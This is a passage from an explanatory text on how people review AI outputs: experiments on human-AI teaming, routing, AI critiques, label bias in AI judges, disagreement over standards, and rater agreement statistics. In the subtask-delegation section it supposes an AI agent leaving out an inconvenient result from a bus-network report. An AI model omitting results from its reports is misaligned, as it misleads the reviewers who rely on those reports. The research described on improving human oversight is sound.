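People and model together did better than either alone, but the experiment was very small. Each figure for participants comes from four people and 100 questions. A fifth person in each group scored far higher than the others without help (84% and 89%) and beat the model, so Bowman and colleagues left both out. The design requires people who know less than the model, but removing the strongest participants also makes it harder to notice when the model's help is useless. Participants saw the correct answer after every question, which a real reviewer would not. They also became overconfident. When their combined answer to an exam question had the highest possible confidence,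 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026, *Confirmation Bias*) went back to the conversations to see how participants had achieved these scores. On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. They did best when they sent none. The researchers suggest that people often answered by themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's.

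A made-up case shows how well this can work. Suppose someone knows the answers to 40% of the questions and guesses the rest from four options, for a score of 55%. The model gets 65% right, whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person accepts the model's answer whenever they would have had to guess, their score is:

0.40 + 0.60 × 0.65 = 0.79

Together, the person and the model score 79%, well above either alone, although the person has not evaluated any of the model's arguments. If the model knew everything the person knew, a person using the same strategy would accept all its answers.

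The evidence for this explanation is indirect, since harder questions probably led to both longer conversations and more mistakes. Recchia and colleagues also found no such pattern for the story questions. Nobody could know those answers in advance, and participants reported asking the model for quotations, which they could check against the text. Deferring therefore does not explain everything Bowman and colleagues found.

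### Research that strengthened wrong beliefs

Recchia and colleagues then ran a larger experiment in which people had time to check the AI's answers. They gave 106 freelancers 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants first estimated how likely each of two possible answers was. They then read an answer from GPT-4, knowing that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online before giving a final estimate. Half of them also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

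Participants with the list got 73% of the questions right, and those without it got 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19). GPT-4 itself got 75% right, so someone who accepted all its answers without doing the 16 hours of research would have done about as well. In a preliminary experiment with 192 people, those who could only chat with a weaker model got 69% right, while that model alone got 75%.

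After doing their research, participants in the main experiment were more confident in GPT-4's answers than before, even when those answers were wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers, so the research was of some use. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is right and pay too little attention to evidence against it. One participant who settled on a wrong answer had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

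Some increase in confidence after a fruitless search is reasonable. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and a search would expose 30% of wrong answers without ever casting doubt on a right one. If the search finds nothing wrong, the chance that the answer is right becomes:

0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.70) ≈ 81%

But a reviewer who believes that the search would expose 90% of wrong answers will arrive at 97%. That reviewer overestimates the search. Experts thought that only 39% of the research points for the 12 questions GPT-4 had answered wrongly were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer, so a participant could work through most of the list without finding the problem.

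Everyone in the experiment saw GPT-4's answer before starting their research, so the results don't separate the effect of bias from the difficulty of surgery and contract law. A group that did its research before seeing the answer would have helped. The extended version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), calls for tests of whether extra time helps or hurts when a judge's first belief is wrong.

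### Choosing between a human answer and an AI answer

People and an AI system can also answer separately, with a rule to decide whose answer to use. This can beat both of them only if they make different mistakes, which researchers call complementarity. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, express the possible benefit with two quantities. Ω is the share of questions that people get right and the AI system gets wrong, and R is the share where the reverse happens. A perfect rule would pick the right answer whenever either side had it:

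accuracy of a perfect rule = AI accuracy + Ω

gain over the better of the two = the smaller of Ω and R

Practical rules for choosing between an AI system's answer and a person's have to rely on an estimate of which is right, usually based on how confident each side is. The simplest kind of confidence-based routing keeps the AI system's answer if the system's confidence is above a threshold and uses a person's answer otherwise.

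Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), tested routing on 1,886 questions from nine sources, covering specialised knowledge, fact-checking, long documents and deception detection. More than 420 people without special expertise answered the questions, as did OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Xu and colleagues dropped one source on which the model made almost no mistakes, used 40% of the remaining questions to set the routing thresholds, and kept 952 for the test. The model got 68.9% right, and the majority vote of the human raters got 49.9%. The best routing rule got 69.3%, about four more correct answers than the model alone. The study was far too small to detect such a slight improvement reliably.

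Even a perfect rule for when to choose the person's answer over the model's could not have gained much, because people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions. The model's confidence was also a poor guide to which questions those were, since it was often about as high for wrong answers as for right ones. On the deception questions, it was no better than chance.

In their follow-up, Shi and colleagues chose 3,957 questions that both people and AI models often get wrong. Groups of three raters, deciding by vote, got 62.5% right, and Anthropic's Sonnet got 65.3%. A rule that always chose correctly between the raters' answer and Sonnet's would have scored 78.0%, a gain (Ω) of 12.7 percentage points over Sonnet alone. Human answers also complemented a model better than a second model's answers did. On the test questions, a perfect choice between Sonnet and Google's Gemini would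 have reached only 74.9%, compared with 78% to 79% for either model paired with people.

None of the routing rules came close to this. Shi and colleagues tested them on 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human–AI pairing. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, the average score was 0.3 points below that of the better single source. People had knowledge that the models lacked, but the rules could not identify when to rely on it.

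### Help that passes on the AI's mistakes

Both teams also tried to make the raters more accurate. Xu and colleagues showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on questions where the model had little confidence. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. But it rose 17.4 points where the model's answer was right and only 5.3 points, which could be chance, where it was wrong, so people were mostly adopting correct suggestions. They also tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

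The other method was subtask delegation. The model split each question into about nine smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and left the rest, about a fifth, to a person. It then combined all the answers. This improved accuracy by 25 points on questions about long stories and by 10 on fact-checking, where the parts were largely independent, but lowered it by 41.7 points on a set of graduate-level science questions. These figures are rough because the test had only 122 questions from eight sources.

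The method reportedly scored 0% on deception in all three sets of questions. The model had divided up the subject of each conversation instead of the question about it. When the task was to decide whether an AI system was behaving suspiciously in a conversation about gardening, the subtasks were about gardening. The people answering them were never asked about the suspicious behaviour, so they had no chance to report it. If a review of the bus report were split up this way, the subtasks might cover timetables and census tables, but never whether the agent had left out an inconvenient result.

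Shi and colleagues adapted both methods to avoid these problems. They showed raters three answers suggested by Sonnet, in random order and without stating Sonnet's confidence, and had Gemini explain how each subtask related to the overall question. The table compares groups of raters with and without this help.

| Kind of help | All questions | Questions the AI got wrong | Questions the AI got right |
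|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answers (Sonnet) | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | up 7.3 points |
| Subtasks (Gemini) | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | up 11.5 points |

With subtasks, people became more accurate overall but less useful as a check on the AI system. Suggested answers also made people less useful as a check, although overall scores barely changed. Out of every 1,000 questions, groups without help were right on 127 that Sonnet got wrong, while groups with help were right on about 71 of these.

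These comparisons do not prove that the help caused the loss, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge. The assistants also lacked the web search that the models had used for some of their own answers, so their suggestions may sometimes have been worse. But the details are consistent with people following the model. On one set of questions about deception, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong and another suggestion was right, raters who chose a suggestion picked the right one only 11% of the time. They could not see which answer Sonnet preferred, so perhaps its explanation for the wrong answer was more convincing. On questions about different cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people reviewed its answers and seldom added their own.

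### Evidence without a verdict

Researchers at Google DeepMind had more success with a narrower task. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether individual sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. They also built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded any results in the wrong format. The fact-checker's final answer was the majority verdict among the remaining results, and its confidence was the share of those results that gave that verdict.

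On all 1,918 sentences, the fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time and the majority of human raters 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the fact-checker was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people. Leaving those sentences to people therefore gained 10.8 points on 14.6% of the material:

0.146 × 10.8 ≈ 1.6 points

This brought the total to 89.3%. Routing worked here because the fact-checker was less accurate when it was less confident, while people's accuracy fell much less in those cases. In Xu and colleagues' study, the model's confidence was not a reliable sign of its accuracy. Jain and colleagues chose the threshold using the same sentences on which they reported the result, so the 89.3% may be slightly too high.

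They then varied what raters could see of the fact-checker's work on the difficult sentences. When raters saw its reasoning and verdicts, they did much better if the overall verdict was right and significantly worse if it was wrong. When they saw only the search results and quotations, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the hidden verdict was right and did not fall where it was wrong (61.5% without help and 64.0% with it). Showing raters opposing AI arguments, as in debate, brought no improvement.

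A likely reason is that a quotation can be useful even if the AI system draws the wrong conclusion from it. The rater doesn't have to search for evidence but still has to decide what it shows. With this form of help and a majority vote, routing reached 91.3%. Some of that gain may have come from practice, since people from the earlier experiments could take part again.

By a later round, practice had raised the same pool of raters' accuracy without help from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. The quotations no longer made a difference, and the full display with verdicts and confidence scores made raters less accurate than they were alone. Routing still helped, with a combined score of 90.3%. Jain and colleagues also offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay for getting at least 80% right, but those who saw the verdicts still followed the wrong ones too often. A city that tests an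 AI assistant on new staff may therefore need to test it again once they know the job.

### Critiques that point to a fault

An AI system can also help by looking for faults in the work. In an early test, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022) asked people to criticise short summaries, some of which contained a deliberate flaw. People found the deliberate flaw 45% of the time when they were shown up to eight AI-written criticisms, compared with 27% without them. The people who wrote the summaries judged 71% of the criticisms made with AI help valid, compared with 73% of those made without it. The extra criticisms were therefore not just bad suggestions that people had accepted without checking.

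In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues applied the idea to code with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to find errors. Paid reviewers who started from its comments wrote more thorough reviews than reviewers working alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's own. The assisted reviewers helped mainly by removing invented bugs and trivial complaints. They often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added new ones.

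McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a person had rated "flawless", skipping its usual final step of generating many critiques and picking the best. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person who could see the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without a critic, second reviewers lowered the rating of "flawless" answers that much only 6% of the time. The comparison favors the critic, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, while the 6% covers "flawless" answers in general.

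Unlike a suggested answer, a criticism identifies a particular fault that the reviewer can often check quickly, and it gives them a reason to doubt the output. But Jain and colleagues point out that, with CriticGPT, people and AI together did not outperform the AI system alone. Their study and that of Shi and colleagues use this standard, which is harder to meet than improving on people who work alone.

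### Confident writing

The way an answer is written can mislead people even when they have no assistant. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave AI models hidden instructions to write either assertively or cautiously. Paid raters looked for errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The raters missed many factual errors, and missed more in the assertive answers. They also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer.

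Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality were strongly correlated (0.68, where 1 is perfect). That alone doesn't show that an assertive tone raises ratings, since better answers may also sound more confident. The comparison of missed errors is stronger evidence, although the researchers who supplied the reference judgements were testing their own hypothesis.

Jain and colleagues ran a newer but less direct test, in which they varied a displayed confidence score instead of the writing. On sentences where the fact-checker was wrong, raters who saw its verdict and score did significantly worse than raters without help. With the verdict alone, the drop fell just short of significance, so the score may have added little. The scores on these sentences were all 62% or lower, yet people still followed the verdicts.

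### An answer key for every question

All these experiments measure accuracy against answers the researchers treated as correct. Shi and colleagues accepted only datasets whose reference answers they judged to be at least 90% accurate. Even their questions about values and fairness had reference answers, so a rater who applied a different standard would have counted as wrong. Jain and colleagues note that there may be no good way to get such answers for moral questions. The results therefore show how well people check work with AI help, but not whether that help can settle a disagreement about criteria.

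In the bus example, suppose ten planners review the report. Five think a reasonable walk to a stop is 400 metres, and the other five accept 800. An AI assistant then argues for 800 metres, and three planners switch from 400 to 800. Measured accuracy would rise from 50% to 80% if the answer key gave 800 metres, but fall to 20% if it gave 400. Without a key, the experiment would show only that the assistant had persuaded three people.

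## Why do informed reviewers disagree about what is good?

Suppose every figure in the bus report is right and two council members accept them all, but one votes for Plan A and the other for Plan B.

### Four sources of disagreement

The two members may be using different criteria. One wants the network to reduce car traffic, while the other wants to keep every stop that residents already use. Each may think the other has ignored the main issue.

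They may also share the same criteria and weigh them differently. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, a study of how people judge short stories, start from a simple formula for this. A reader's verdict on a text is a weighted sum of its features:

U = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x is how much of a feature the text has, and w is how much the reader cares about that feature. The same formula works for buses. Suppose both members give Plan A 9 out of 10 for ridership and 4 for coverage, and give Plan B 6 and 8. If a member puts a weight of w on ridership and 1 − w on coverage, the totals are:

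Plan A: 9w + 4(1 − w) = 4 + 5w

Plan B: 6w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 2w

Plan A wins if w, the weight on ridership, is above 4/7, or about 57%. A member who gives ridership a weight of 70% scores Plan A 7.5 and the other plan 6.6, while one who gives it 50% scores them 6.5 and 7. The two members agree on how each plan scores on each criterion but prefer different plans. Those scores also involve a judgement, because somebody had to decide how many extra passengers are worth one point.

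A vague criterion can hide a disagreement. Both members might want a "fair" network, but one means a stop within reach of every household, and the other means more buses in the crowded districts where few people own cars. They may not notice the difference until they compare their verdicts on particular neighbourhoods.

Finally, they may be judging for different users. One may be thinking of today's passengers and the other of people who would take the bus if one came near them. They could agree completely about which plan suits which group and still prefer different plans. The same goes for how the report is written, since a council member may find it clear while an engineer who has to build on it finds it too thin.

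These sources of disagreement are easy to confuse. If the members define "fair" and each insists on their own definition, they already disagreed about criteria before they defined the word.

### Words that people keep arguing over

The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in 1956 that some disputes over words are genuine even though argument cannot settle them. He called the words "essentially contested concepts", and his examples included art, democracy and social justice. People use such a word to praise something. The thing they praise has several parts, which people can rank differently, and the word's meaning can shift as circumstances change. Each side also knows that others use the word differently and defends its own use against theirs.

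Gallie added two conditions to separate these concepts from words that people merely confuse. All sides must trace their use of the concept to a shared example whose authority they accept, and their rivalry must plausibly help develop what was good in that example.

"A good bus network" meets most of these conditions. The phrase expresses praise, it covers waiting times, reach and fares, and a pandemic or a new suburb can change what people expect from a network. It fits the shared-example condition less well, because the two council members may admire the networks of quite different cities.

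That weakness matters for a common objection to Gallie, which is that people who apply different criteria may not share a concept at all and may just be talking past each other. Gallie's answer was the shared example, but the bus case may not have one. The council could try giving the two senses of "fair" separate names. The members might then agree that Plan B is fair in one sense and Plan A in the other. But the city can pay for only one network, so they would still disagree about what to do.

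### Neither better, nor worse, nor equal

Gallie wrote about disputes between people, but a single council member can also be unable to rank the plans. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls such options "on a par".

Her argument starts with a member who thinks neither plan is better. If the plans were equal, any improvement to one would make that one better. Adding one early-morning bus to Plan A at no extra cost clearly improves it, but the member may still not think it beats Plan B. If so, the original plans were not equal.

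Chang's other step is meant to show that the two plans can be compared. A terrible version of Plan A that carries almost nobody is plainly worse than Plan B, so those two are comparable. That version could be improved by a few passengers at a time until it becomes the real Plan A. Chang finds it implausible that any one of these tiny improvements could suddenly make comparison impossible. If that is right, the real plans are comparable too, and parity is the only relation left.

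If the plans are on a par, two informed people can choose differently without either making a mistake. A weighted sum with fixed weights can't represent parity. The plans tie only when w is exactly 4/7, and a single extra passenger would break the tie, so no exact weights describe someone who stays undecided after Plan A gains a whole bus.

John Broome and other philosophers have objected that "better" may be vague. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing enough grains does, so an argument made of tiny steps can go wrong even when each step looks sound. On this view, it is indeterminate whether Plan A is better, and there is no need for a fourth relation. The council would be in much the same position either way, because neither plan is determinately better on either account.

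### Correct proofs and the purpose of mathematics

Such disputes occur even in mathematics, where Lean can certify a proof that nobody has read. Mathematicians are now arguing publicly about what a certified proof is worth.

*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) is a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They accept that AI can now solve major open problems in many fields, but they object to AI companies using solved problems as a benchmark. In their view, solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding.

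The signatories argue that solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new ideas, because it was hard to do without them. Other mathematicians then studied the solution, gave talks about it and simplified it, until ideally a student could read it in a textbook. Supervisors also gave students problems mainly to develop their skills. An AI system can produce a solution without any of this happening. The signatories add that companies often rush to announce results, which leaves no time to isolate the new methods or credit earlier work.

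Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, agreed with much of the declaration but did not sign it. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) describes a spectrum of mathematicians, from those who mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that, to those who mainly want to understand and value problems as a means to that. He thinks this variety has been good for mathematics, and does not want to tell a large share of his colleagues, or himself, that their temperament is wrong.

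Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026 and did not sign either, is near the problem-solving end. According to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), he most loves solving hard problems and being the first to solve them. He also worries that the field is in jeopardy. Gowers agrees that there is a crisis, and says that AI's progress has removed one of the main motivations for his own group's research. So the disagreement is not simply between people who fear AI and people who welcome it.

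Tao and Gowers both value solutions and understanding but rank them differently. Others disagree about what understanding is. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that the meaning of understanding keeps changing. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Mathematicians also routinely use theorems they have not fully understood. Nguyen therefore sees building on a machine-generated proof as an extension of normal practice.

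The comparison is weaker than it looks, because someone who uses a theorem without digesting it usually relies on other people who did. Many mathematicians each understand part of the proof about finite simple groups, but at first nobody may understand a machine's proof. Nguyen expects groups of mathematicians to interpret such proofs afterwards, but the signatories doubt that there will be time if results keep arriving faster. Nguyen also calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury" if the aim is to discover what is true. Discovering what is true is a different criterion from understanding, and it suits an AI company, though this does not make it wrong.

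The other response, by the postdoctoral researcher M. Levent Doğan, supports the declaration's criterion but accuses mathematicians of not applying it. Universities have long judged researchers by their publication lists, and departments count papers and citations. Doğan thinks it strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. Reviewers can therefore disagree with their own institution, and with their own past decisions, about what counts as good work.

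### Requiring authors to explain their work

Theoretical computer scientists have already had to turn this argument into rules. STOC, one of their leading conferences, sets out changes for its 2027 edition in *Explaining the New Policies*. Its committee worries that people can now use AI to solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them. Such authors could not answer basic questions about their own papers, and STOC exists partly so that researchers can learn from one another in person.

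Each author may submit at most five papers, under their own name, and the organisers publish every submission. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. Each paper also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which a human author appears and explains the problem, the main ideas of the proof and why the result matters. AI can help with the slides.

A correct proof of an important result may therefore no longer be enough. It is less clear how much the explanation counts. The committee says that reviewers are still mainly judging the paper. But STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk "with no consideration of the technical merits", and also make watching the video optional. If a correct and important paper comes with a muddled talk, a reviewer who skips the video might accept the paper and one who watches it might reject it, and both would be following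 the rules.

The video is also an indirect test of what the Fields medallists care about. A good talk suggests that the author understands the proof, but the proof may still teach other people very little. And some authors who understand their work well are poor speakers.

The committee describes the rules as experiments. STOC lists 1,665 submissions for 2027, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years. This is slightly more than the 1,200 to 1,600 the committee had thought reasonable to expect. According to STOC's *Call for Papers*, authors will hear decisions on 1 February 2027, so it is too early to know whether the videos help.

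### Expert and general readers of fiction

Mathematicians who disagree about a proof's value can still agree that it is valid. Fiction has no equivalent of validity, so it is a good place to look for differences between groups of readers.

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), several AI models and 28 writers from leading US creative writing programmes wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors. Readers chose between a human passage and an AI passage without knowing which was which. The readers were 516 college-educated general readers and the same 28 writers, who served as experts and never judged their own work.

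ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini wrote some of the AI passages when prompted with the human writers' instructions, which included 20 sample excerpts. The rest came from fine-tuned models. For 30 of the authors, the researchers trained a version of ChatGPT further on each author's complete works. The table shows roughly how often readers chose the AI passage. The figures for prompted models are calculated from the odds ratios in the paper.

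| | Expert readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Better written, prompted AI | 27% | 57% |
| Better written, fine-tuned AI | 58% | 70% |
| Closer to the author's style, prompted AI | 29% | 51% |
| Closer to the author's style, fine-tuned AI | 74% | 80% |

The gap between expert and general readers depended on what they were reading. With prompted AI, the two groups reached opposite verdicts about which passages were better written. With fine-tuned AI, both favoured the AI, though general readers did so by a wider margin. One reason may be that fine-tuning removed clichés and other marks of AI writing, which expert readers had penalised but general readers had not.

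The general readers barely agreed with one another, so their 57% may reflect many different tastes and some careless choices. The passages were also short, and the models were from 2024.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, examined the reasons readers gave for their preferences. The study appears to share its writers and passages with the earlier one, so it adds little evidence for the preferences themselves, but it does show that general readers and experts used different criteria. General readers mostly mentioned flow, organisation and clarity, and often said that a passage was "easier to follow". Experts discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax, and how these served the meaning.

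The experts may have learned what to look for from their training. Chakrabarty and Dhillon note that American writing programmes taught "Show, don't tell" in the 1940s and 1950s and "Find your voice" in the 1960s and 1970s. All 28 experts lived in the United States, and nearly all had studied on similar programmes. Experts from another country or period might have agreed with one another just as much, but on a different standard.

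Marco and colleagues found a similar split when they reanalysed five earlier studies with 101 readers and 1,471 stories. For each reader, they trained a model to predict preferences from 17 measurable features of the stories. They then grouped readers by the features that mattered most in the predictions, without using information about the readers' backgrounds. One group, mostly ordinary readers, cared more about sentence structure, vocabulary and readability. The other, mostly critics and professional writers, cared more about the range of themes, the rhythm of the sentences and changes in emotion.

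However, the two kinds of reader read different stories. In one dataset, business students compared film synopses by ordinary writers with synopses by a small AI model, and preferred the AI's 58% of the time. In another, experts compared stories from *The New Yorker* with stories by early chatbots, and preferred the chatbots' 2% of the time. Much of that difference must come from the stories. The experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues is better evidence because both groups judged the same pairs.

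A publisher who knows all this still has to decide whose judgement to follow. If the aim is to sell books, the general readers are the relevant users, and their preference for clear prose is not a mistake for the experts to correct.

### Knowing who wrote it

Readers can also change their verdict when they are told who wrote a text. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells a small incident on a bus in 99 styles. They took 30 of the retellings, in English translation, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. They asked 556 people and 13 AI models which version better matched the intended style, such as a sonnet or Cockney dialect. Some judges saw no author labels, some saw correct ones and some saw swapped ones. The table shows how often each group chose GPT-4's version.

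| | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| AI judges | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

Human and AI judges both favoured whatever was labelled as human, the AI judges much more strongly. The people only chose between versions, so the experiment does not show whether their criteria changed. The AI judges also explained their choices, and their explanations often changed with the label. When the labels were correct, one model praised the phonetic spelling in the human Cockney version for its "deep commitment to representing the Cockney accent". When the labels were swapped, another model called the same version "nearly incomprehensible".

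To measure this, Haverals and Martin compared 5,846 pairs of explanations from a larger experiment. In each pair, the same model discussed the same two texts, once with correct labels and once with swapped ones. When a model cited a rule of the style both times, such as a metre or a banned letter, the argument switched to favour the other text in 30% of cases, compared with 13% for arguments about originality and 9% for arguments about clarity. Arguments that switched nearly always moved to the text labelled as human. The models wrote their explanations after choosing, so these may be justifications rather than the real reasons.

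The label affected the AI judges even where the rule was easy to check. One exercise bans the letter "e", but GPT-4's version used it nine times. The AI judges chose this version in 11 of 38 cases when it was labeled as AI-written and in 23 of 36 when it was labeled as human-written. People chose it in 12 of 31 cases with the AI label and 6 of 33 with the human label, so the human label did not make them more forgiving. These samples are small, but they suggest people followed a clear rule better than the AI judges did.

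In this experiment, any effect of the label was a bias, because the question was only which text matched a style. In other settings, who wrote the text can be a legitimate criterion. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of their expert writers after telling them that they had preferred AI passages. Some began to question their criteria for good writing, and some put less weight on aesthetic quality and more on the writer's process and intention. A reader who values a novel as one person's attempt to communicate with another has a reason to care who wrote it, so this shift need not be an excuse for having chosen the AI passages.

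Similarly, a reviewer of the bus report may see the 800-metre rule as professional convention if they believe an experienced consultant chose it, but as an unexplained assumption if they believe an AI agent did. The reviewer would be right to ask for a reason in either case.

### Standards that change during grading

Reviewers would struggle to avoid these problems by agreeing on a full list of criteria before they start, because people need to grade outputs to find out what their criteria are. Shreya Shankar and colleagues called this criteria drift in their 2024 paper *Who Validates the Validators?* They had built a tool that helps software developers write criteria for a language model's outputs and check an AI judge against their own grades. The nine practitioners who tried it kept changing their standards as they graded. Some added criteria after seeing a kind of failure they had not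 expected, and others reinterpreted an existing criterion in light of what the model tended to produce.

This can make two reviewers disagree even if they end up with the same standards. Suppose both start with the same rubric for the 60 decisions in the bus report, but one reads from the beginning and the other from the end. At decision 35, each realises that the agent should have explained how its choices affect people on low incomes. The first reviewer then applies this criterion to decisions 35 to 60, and the second applies it to decisions 35 down to 1. Unless they go back and regrade, decision 35 is the only one that both have judged by the new standard.

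Nine people using one tool can show that drift happens, but not how often it happens or how much it changes the results. The fiction studies do not answer these questions, because their writers and AI judges changed their criteria in response to information about authorship. A direct test could give two groups the same outputs in opposite orders and have everyone regrade their first few at the end. It would also need to separate learning from fatigue, because a reviewer who relaxes a rule after seeing an agent break it 20 times may have realised that the rule was too strict, or may have got used to the fault.

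The dispute over mathematics suggests that even careful people leave criteria off their lists when nearly all the work they see meets them. For most of STOC's history, the organisers had little reason to ask whether authors understood their own proofs, because it was hard to write a proof without understanding it. This criterion became worth writing down only when AI began to produce papers whose authors did not understand the proofs.

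## How can a reviewer's error be told from a difference in standards?

Suppose two planners rate the coverage chapter of the bus report 6 and 8 out of 10. One of them may have misread a table, or both may have read it correctly but want different things from a bus network. The scores alone don't show which is the case. A misreading should be corrected, but a difference in standards needs a decision by the council.

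### What goes into a rating

A simple model treats a rating as the sum of four parts:

rating = item's quality + reviewer's severity + reviewer's taste + random inconsistency

Severity is how high or low a reviewer scores everything. Taste is how much more or less they like this particular item than their severity would predict. Random inconsistency is whatever would change if they rated the same item again on another day. Suppose the two planners rate four chapters:

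| Chapter | First planner | Second planner |
|---|---|---|
| Timetables | 8 | 6 |
| Costs | 7 | 5 |
| Passengers | 9 | 7 |
| Coverage | 6 | 8 |

The second planner's average is one point lower, so the expected score for coverage is 5, but the actual score is 8. The three extra points may reflect taste, because this planner cares about coverage, or they may come from a slip or a misread table. If the planner would misread the table the same way every time, the mistake is stable and specific to one chapter, so it is counted as taste in the model.

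"Quality" in the model is also only what the reviewers' judgments have in common, so if every planner overlooks the same error, the chapter's estimated quality goes up.

Severity is the easiest part to estimate, and it can be large. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied 2,611 recordings of job interviews conducted by an AI agent. From late May, two reviewers each scored about half of every batch. The newer reviewer's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower, a much bigger difference than the agent's usual change between batches. The agent's average scores showed no improvement between March and August. After correcting for severity, Zhang and Esposito found that the agent had improved by about 0.1 standard deviations a month, and that the stricter reviewer's arrival had hidden this. The correction assumes that neither reviewer got harder interviews.

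The newer reviewer was stricter about only some things. The two reviewers barely differed on whether the video froze, but differed by 1.4 standard deviations on latency, the delay before the agent replies. The newer reviewer reported critical failures in fewer interviews (2.0%, compared with 5.0% for the other reviewer). Zhang and Esposito conclude that a reviewer's severity matters most when judging a degree, such as how long a pause is too long, and hardly at all when recording an event.

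A difference in severity is not necessarily an error, because people can reasonably disagree about how long a pause is too long. Correcting for severity makes the two reviewers' scores comparable, but Zhang and Esposito point out that it cannot show which of them is right about the agent. Exam researchers use a similar correction, the many-facet Rasch model, which places candidates, questions and markers on one scale. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) adds that a marker's severity can drift and needs monitoring.

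### What kappa measures

Researchers usually start by measuring inter-rater agreement, which is how closely separate reviewers' ratings of the same items match. The simplest measure is the share of items on which they agree. But two reviewers who approve almost everything will agree most of the time even if neither looks at the work. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each reviewer kept their own approval rate but chose which items to approve at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

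Suppose two reviewers judge 100 outputs. They approve 70 together and reject 10 together, and each approves 80 in all. Their raw agreement is 0.80. By chance, both would approve 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the outputs and both would reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so chance agreement is 0.68. Then:

κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

Either carelessness or different standards could produce this result. Perhaps each output has a right verdict, 89 of them are good, and each reviewer carelessly misjudges about 11% of all the outputs. Or perhaps neither reviewer makes any mistakes. Both reject 10 outputs with wrong figures, but one also rejects 10 others that have no maps, and the other also rejects a different 10 that ignore passengers on low incomes. Kappa is about 0.375 in both cases, so kappa alone can't distinguish between them.

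Kappa also depends on how common approval is. If the reviewers had still disagreed about 20 outputs, but had both approved 40 and both rejected 40, with each approving 50 in total, kappa would be 0.60.

Differences in how severely raters score can alone make their agreement look poor. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), four raters scored the same 148 submissions, and their average scores ranged from 3.05 to 5.36. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure related to kappa that allows any number of raters and scores on a scale, was close to zero. But the correlations between raters' scores for each team were 0.35 to 0.55, so the raters partly agreed on which teams were better. Subtracting each rater's average from their scores would remove the difference in severity without changing how any rater ranked the submissions.

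### Asking the same person again

Having reviewers rate the same items twice isolates random inconsistency. In the example with 100 outputs, the careless reviewers would each change about 20 verdicts the second time if their slips were independent, while the reviewers with different standards would change none.

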